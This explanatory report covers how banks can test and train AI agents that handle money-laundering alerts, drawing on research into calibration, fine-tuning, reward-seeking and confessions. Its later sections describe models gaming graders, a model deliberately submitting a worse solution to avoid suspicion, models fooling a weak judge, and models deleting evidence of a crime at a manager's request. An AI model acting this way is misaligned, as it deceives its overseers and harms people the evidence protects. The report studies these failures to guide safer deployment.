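A bank can place invented customers with known histories in the agent's queue. Unlike altered drafts, which test only the reviewer, invented customers test the whole investigation, including whether the agent opens the owner's personal account. If the agent clears 6 of 200 planted laundering cases, its estimated miss rate is 3%, although the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. A random sample of cleared alerts measures the miss rate poorly because it contains so few laundering cases. The bank should also plant innocent customers who look suspicious, because otherwise an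 agent could get a perfect score by escalating everyone.

Planted cases include only the schemes that their author thought of. Replaying old cases with known outcomes tests the agent on real behaviour, but the bank has to restore each file to what it contained on the day of the alert. If Cole's oven invoice arrived on 2 April and the bank decided on 30 March, the agent must not see it. Web searches need the same cut-off date, since a later article about a conviction would reveal the outcome. Resolved cases are also atypical, because someone had to suspect the customer and investigate before the truth came out. A high score on them may therefore be poor evidence of how well the agent would detect schemes that nobody noticed.

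For cases without a known outcome, two investigators can decide independently, without seeing the agent's recommendation, and a third can settle disagreements. The two investigators' agreement rate can be high by chance, because most alerts are cleared. If each escalated 5% of alerts at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Agreement of 92% is therefore barely better than chance at that escalation rate, and an agent that agrees with an investigator 92% of the time may have learned only that most alerts are innocent.

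Double review can also help estimate how many misses the checkers overlook. Suppose two investigators check the same sample of cleared alerts. One finds 12 misses, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second investigator found half of the first one's misses, which suggests that the second found about half of all the misses. The estimated total is therefore 20, and the two investigators together have found 16. This estimate assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If they tend to overlook the same cases, the real total is higher.

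The bank should repeat its tests whenever the model, the prompt or a data source changes, and compare decisions case by case. An update could correct 40 wrong decisions in 1,000 and turn 40 correct ones into errors, which would leave the accuracy figure unchanged. If the new errors all involved customers who use informal transfers, the bank would have a serious problem that it couldn't see in the overall figure. Running each version several times helps separate the effect of the update from ordinary variation. The bank should also keep some test cases hidden from the developers, because a team can tune an agent to do well on a familiar test.

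### What US guidance asks for

SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from 2011, was the main American standard for testing bank models until *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other banking regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on how SR 11-7's principles applied to systems for detecting money laundering.

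The new guidance does not cover simple fixed rules or generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. In the bakery case, it would cover a statistical model that scored the deposits, but not a rule that flags repeated deposits below $10,000 or the agent that investigates the alert. The guidance leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for excluded tools under its own risk management. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

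Some of its advice is still useful for agents. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators recommend "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's output with what actually happened, including for products that a bank buys from vendors. Unlike a lender, which can wait to see whether a borrower repays, a bank that clears a money-laundering alert has no set date when it will learn whether it was right, so it has to test the agent on planted and replayed cases instead.

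The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". They do not appear to have made that request by early December.

The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for AI to its examiners on 4 November. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) takes its title from the US administration's new name for AI and is most relevant to generative and agentic systems. It suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology. For example, it notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. By that logic, an agent that clears alerts alone needs more testing than one that only recommends what to do with them. An agent that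 drafts suspicious activity reports may also need more testing than the example suggests, because a report leaves the bank and can affect the person it names.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Missing a money launderer could be one such event. But the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks, so an American bank still has no official miss rate to meet or sample size to use.

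### Keeping records of decisions not to report

Checking cleared alerts is much easier if the bank has recorded each decision, but US regulators do not require this. In 2006, FinCEN encouraged banks to document decisions not to file. Mondaq quotes Treasury Under Secretary Hurley acknowledging the industry's complaint that the documentation expected of banks had become "increasingly onerous". According to the October 2025 answers, a bank that chooses to keep a record usually needs only a short statement, with more detail for complex cases.

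That is reasonable relief for an analyst who would otherwise have to type out the reasons for closing hundreds of harmless alerts. It is harder to justify for an agent, because ordinary software can easily save the agent's searches, the records it retrieved, the policy and model version it used, and its decision. A short statement such as "deposits consistent with catering income" would not show a checker that the agent had accepted Cole's word and never searched for his personal account. The statement may also be wrong about the reason for the decision, since a model's explanation can differ from what determined the outcome.

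If a bank saved everything the agent saw, it would hold a larger file on many innocent customers, and an examiner could use a flawed record as evidence against the bank. These risks may lead a bank to keep as little as the rules allow. But if it discards what the agent saw, it can't replay the case after an update or distinguish an error in the agent's judgement from a gap in its search.

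## Training a model to report evidence truthfully and state its uncertainty

Once a bank knows how often its agent invents things, it can try to train the agent to do so less often and to show where a draft is unsure. A report on the bakery can be uncertain in three separate ways: a record may be wrong, a conclusion may not follow from the records, and the conduct may not be a crime. A good narrative words each of these differently, because different evidence would settle them:

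| Uncertainty | Faulty wording | Better wording | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record right? | "The bakery normally takes in up to $25,000 a month in cash." | "In 2019 Mr Cole estimated cash deposits of up to $25,000 a month." | Earlier deposits, tax records |
| Does the inference follow? | "The bakery sent the deposited cash to Hong Kong." | "The bakery wired $128,000 the day after the last deposit. The bank has not established which money paid for the wire." | The account balance before the deposits |
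| Is the conduct criminal? | "Mr Cole was structuring his deposits." | "The deposits are consistent with structuring. The bank does not know why each was below $10,000." | Evidence of Cole's purpose |

A single score would combine these uncertainties and hide which one is largest. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the records are right, an 80% chance that the inference follows from them, and a 50% chance that the conduct is then criminal. Multiplying these gives 38%. The result is also 38% if there is a 50% chance that the records concern the right man and the other two probabilities are 80% and 95%. In that second case, a date of birth might settle the man's identity in minutes, while establishing motive in the first might take a police investigation.

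Hedging every sentence is no better than hedging none:

> It appears that the bakery may have made approximately 14 deposits, which could potentially suggest possible structuring.

The ledger shows exactly 14 deposits, so it is wrong to qualify the count with "may" or "approximately". The hedge should apply to Cole's purpose, which is the only real uncertainty.

Unless a model is specially trained, its hedges are a poor guide to where its errors are. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, so an investigator who checked only the hedged sentences would miss most of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Some of the questions left out whom or what they were about. The models usually either asked for clarification or answered as if the question were complete, and only 5.7% of the answers mentioned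 the gap or the assumption they rested on. An agent makes the same kind of unstated assumption when it treats the Martin Cole in a news article as the bank's customer.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

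Later training could teach the model to express uncertainty, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore rewarding guessing. A search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing.

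Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t. The table shows the expected score at four thresholds:

| Chance of being right | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
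|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

A bank could set the threshold according to the harm a false statement would do. For the sentence "Mr Cole has a fraud conviction", it might choose 99%, which makes the penalty 99 points. The bank can still escalate a case at a 0.5% probability of wrongdoing, as in the earlier example, provided that the sentences in it are almost certainly true.

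For suspicious activity reports, the bank would have to subtract points for missing facts too. The scheme scores an omission as zero, so an agent that was unsure about Cole's explanation could leave it out without losing points. The bank should also reward the agent for opening another record, which is often better than guessing or abstaining.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state how likely it is to be right. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true.

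The Brier score is a penalty that encourages this. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average penalties for claiming 90% and for claiming 70% are:

- Stating 0.9: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25
- Stating 0.7: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

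For a true probability p and a stated confidence q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model's stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero only when q = p. Understating confidence is penalized as much as overstating it by the same amount. For example, when p is 0.75, stating either 0.5 or 1 gives an average penalty of 0.25.

If a model is trained on the Brier score alone, it can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prevent this by adding a point for a right answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence, the expected reward is then p² − (q − p)², which is highest when the model gives its most probable answer and states its true confidence. They prove that this works for any penalty with a suitable upper limit.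 It fails for the logarithmic penalty, another common choice, which has no limit. Even with the added point, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average under that penalty, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero.

They tested the reward with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third. The model therefore often lacked evidence, much as an agent does when a case file has gaps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 examples and also tried it on six unrelated sets of questions:

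| Training | Right answers, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right answers, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points. A model that was right 63% of the time and gave 100% confidence for every answer would have an error of 0.37. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the error with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

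The result on unfamiliar questions matters more for a bank, since its case files look nothing like HotpotQA. An average gap of 21 points is much better than 46, but it is still too large for an investigator to rely on the model's stated confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence levels for contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%, as if it were 80% sure that Cole's cash came from catering and 70% sure that it came from drugs.

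Confidence figures can have low calibration error and still not help an investigator decide which sentences to check. For example, a model that was right 62% of the time and attached "62%" to every sentence would be perfectly calibrated. In the HotpotQA test, the model trained with the calibration reward gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

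The separate confidence model did nearly as well, which is encouraging for banks that can't retrain the model they buy. A simpler correction might also help. If an agent has made 200 statements with 90% confidence and 140 of them were right, the bank can treat its "90%" as 70%. The bank would have to measure this again after each update, with the agent's tools switched on. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search made agents more overconfident, probably because search results are noisy, while tools for running code made them less so. The agent's confidence in a criminal conviction it found online therefore deserves more suspicion than its confidence in a total it calculated from the ledger with code.

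All of these methods need correct answers for training or testing. Statements about records can be checked against the ledger, and investigators can judge many inferences. But it usually remains unknown whether a customer committed a crime, so a reward for confidence about guilt would mostly teach the agent to match past analysts' opinions. A bank would do better to calibrate the agent on records and inferences and keep numerical probabilities of guilt out of its narratives.

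### One confidence score per statement

A report with 20 statements needs 20 confidence scores, because an investigator can do little with a single score for the whole report. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to split its answer into single claims and attach a confidence to each. They found that simply adding the Brier score to the reward worked poorly on long texts. Reinforcement learning compares whole answers, and two answers about the same person contain different claims, so the difference in reward came mostly from what the answers claimed rather than how well each was calibrated. As the model's accuracy improved, it could also get a higher reward by giving every claim a high confidence.

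They therefore trained calibration and accuracy separately. First they checked the claims in the model's answers and had another model correct the confidence scores without changing the claims. They trained the original model to prefer the corrected answers, so that it could learn only from the difference in confidence. Then they trained it for accuracy, using a reward that did not include the confidence scores. This reward subtracted 0.6 points for every claim and added 1 point for each true one. Including a claim therefore raised the expected reward only if the claim had more than a 60% chance of being true, which is the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.6.

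On biographies, the share of the model's claims that were true rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the model judged its own reliability less well, with calibration error rising from 0.124 to 0.189. On FactBench, a set of general questions, calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136, and the chance that the model gave a true claim higher confidence than a false one rose from 54% to 67%.

Liu and Wang suggest deleting claims whose confidence is below a chosen level. This would be risky in a suspicious activity report. The confidence scores have a 67% chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, so any cut-off would delete many true claims and keep some false ones. It might also delete "the wire paid for two ovens", when the agent only needed to attribute the statement to Cole.

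### Fine-tuning on financial text and invented numbers

Banks have many old narratives, and it is tempting to fine-tune a model on them, which means training it further on a small set of examples so that it picks up their style. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested what this kind of training does to numbers. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 1,000 artificial examples of financial writing. Another version also learned from 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculations. All three models then summarised 240 short financial texts, half of which contained no amounts of money. These are the shares of summaries in which software detected an invented amount:

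| Model | Source without amounts | Source with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Trained on financial writing | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The 0.8% is one summary out of 120. The tuned models inserted memorised phrases into many of their summaries. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of one model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the other's. When a source reported that data centre revenue had grown by 142%, the first tuned model wrote that the company had grown by 13% and had revenue of $1.3 billion.

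Training on arithmetic did not help. A model trained only on calculations got better at them, with 32% of its answers within 1% of the right figure, compared with none before. But every calculation example called for a number, so the model never practised saying that the source had none. Li and Liu also trained a model on 3,500 examples of financial writing, to test whether the amount of training was to blame. It invented amounts in 64.6% of all summaries, compared with 90.8% for the model given the same amount of mixed training. That gap is hard to interpret because the model trained on financial writing often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventions.

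The results for sources without amounts are the most reliable, because any amount in those summaries must be invented. For sources with amounts, the software flagged some figures that the untuned model had copied correctly, and these false flags account for most of that model's 11.7%. The study covers one small, fairly old model, artificial training data and company reports. Larger models may invent fewer amounts after similar training. PayPal's fine-tuned model did well on compliance tasks, but fixed rules corrected its output.

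A bank that trains a model on filed narratives without the case files behind them gives the model thousands of amounts, dates and motives with no source. The model may learn to include such details whether or not the case file contains them. It could also reproduce an amount memorised from another customer's report, which would put a false statement in Cole's report and leak confidential information. The bank should pair each narrative with its full case file and include examples where the right output is "the file does not show this". It can also search the trained model's drafts for figures that recur in unrelated cases.

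### Writing for the grader

A bank could instead reward a model for drafts that an examiner would approve, using a judge model to score them in the examiner's place. But a draft can score well without being true. Suppose the judge gives points for covering who, what, when, where, why and how. The bakery's file contains no evidence of Cole's motive, so a draft with an invented motive may score higher than one that lists the motive as unknown. The judge might also penalize careful wording, much as FinGround's detector wrongly flagged words such as "approximately".

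*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models pursue the grader's approval instead of what their developers want. These motives are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards the behavior developers want, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed those preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

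They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The grader's influence grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, so a bank that tested it only under such a grader would get an excellent result.

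To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership, and the measurement correctly showed which of these each model had been trained to please. They also trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These were mostly coding tasks, and the tests used unfinished versions of o3, now an old model, that OpenAI never released. But Højmark and colleagues cite similar signs in newer systems. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. A Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect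 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A bank that trains with a judge should therefore base as much of the reward as possible on facts that software can check against the ledger. It should also have people who played no part in the training score a sample of drafts against the full case files. If the judge's scores keep rising while the reviewers' scores stay flat, the model is learning to raise the judge's scores without improving its drafts.

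### Training a model to admit its faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the answer. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession" that lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any doubtful judgements the model made. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault does not lower the reward for the original answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding the fault.

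In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even though some of the counts were wrong, and admitted this in its confession. A drafting agent makes much the same kind of false claim when it cites a ledger entry that doesn't support its sentence.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

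In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge, and the model learned to fool it. The model's apparent accuracy rose as a result, while its true accuracy fell. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more honest, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures. According to OpenAI, this is because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will accept.

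The experiments were small, and confessions reveal faults without preventing them. When the model failed to confess a fault, it had usually misunderstood an instruction or not noticed its mistake. An agent might therefore confess that it never opened Cole's messages, but not that it attributed another man's conviction to him, since nothing in its reasoning marked the match as doubtful. A query log already shows that the messages were not opened, so confessions would be more useful for judgements the log does not record, such as treating a vague payment reference as evidence of a crime.

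If the bank retrained the model against behavior it had confessed to, the model could get more reward by confessing less, so the bank would have to avoid doing this. The bank may also prefer not to keep confessions that an examiner could use against it, as with its other records.

### When the bank's interest points the other way

Even an honest model works under the bank's instructions, and the bank may want fewer reports, perhaps to save money or to keep a profitable client. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested an extreme version of this conflict on 16 models. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive, protect profits and delete messages that could create liability. One employee found evidence of fraud, planned to tell the authorities and confronted the chief executive. The employee, injured and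 trapped in the basement, then sent a message asking for help. The chief executive asked the model to delete everything the employee had written that day.

In 105 of 160 runs, the models deleted messages that were evidence of a crime. Twelve of the 16 models did so in at least half of their runs, and the other four (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2) never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help in all ten of its runs, while OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 deleted the messages in all ten. Newer models are not always safer, though. Gemini 3 Pro Preview complied in nine of its ten runs. Many of the models wrote in their reasoning that they were hiding evidence of a crime.

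This is one melodramatic scenario, some models may have recognised it as a test, and all the models tested date from January 2026 or earlier. The prompt also came close to ordering the crime, whereas a bank is more likely to apply gentle pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) separates demands from incentives by using two versions of each of its 40 scenarios. One version demands a particular result, and the other only mentions a target that the agent could reach by breaking a rule. For a compliance agent, the demand might be "we must file no more than 50 reports this month", and the incentive might be "management tracks our filing rate".

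People also give in to pressure. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), people acting as financial advisers suppressed fraud warnings more often than seven AI models did when an investor kept pushing for approval. Even before any pressure, the people endorsed fraudulent investments 13.3% of the time, while the models never did. But the investor was a customer, and models give more weight to the operator's instructions, so resistance to investors is weak evidence that an agent would resist the bank that operates it.

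A bank that wants fewer reports should therefore keep that wish out of the agent's prompt. It can set the escalation threshold in ordinary software, where an examiner can read it, and have the agent describe the evidence the same way whatever the threshold is. To test whether a filing target changes what the agent reports, the bank can run the same case files with and without a sentence about the filing rate. If the agent escalates fewer cases or omits damaging facts when the sentence is present, the target is affecting how it reports the evidence. The bank should also test a sentence that encourages more filing, because an agent that has read "regulators have criticised us for filing too little" may leave out Cole's explanation.

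The bank also has to decide what the agent should do if a manager tells the agent to hide something. Rivasseau counts contacting law enforcement as an ideal response, but an agent that wrote to outsiders about a suspicious customer could break the secrecy rule. The agent should refuse, keep the records and alert a compliance officer who does not report to that manager. The bank can also block the agent from deleting records, which works whatever the model's character.

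### What researchers have tried on compliance work

Most of the training methods have no published test on compliance work. Researchers tested calibration rewards on general questions and mathematics, and they tested confidence scores for individual claims on biographies and general questions. They evaluated confessions with general stress tests and studied reward-seeking mainly in coding tasks.

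Compliance studies have mostly changed the system around the model rather than the model itself, as Torres and colleagues did with their rules on citing evidence. ARIA, the TikTok Pay agent that refers doubtful cases to experts, comes closest to rewarding abstention. Naik and colleagues use a judge to check drafts but do not train the drafting model on the judge's verdicts. This avoids training the model to produce whatever the judge approves, although repeatedly rewriting a draft until it passes could have a similar effect.

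A bank can measure the agent's calibration on its own files before any training. It could have the agent draft reports on a few hundred old cases and attach a confidence to each statement. It could then use code to check the statements about records and have two investigators judge the inferences. If the agent made 1,000 statements about records with 99% confidence, about 10 should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the agent errs three times as often as its confidence implies, and the bank can look up which records the agent misread.
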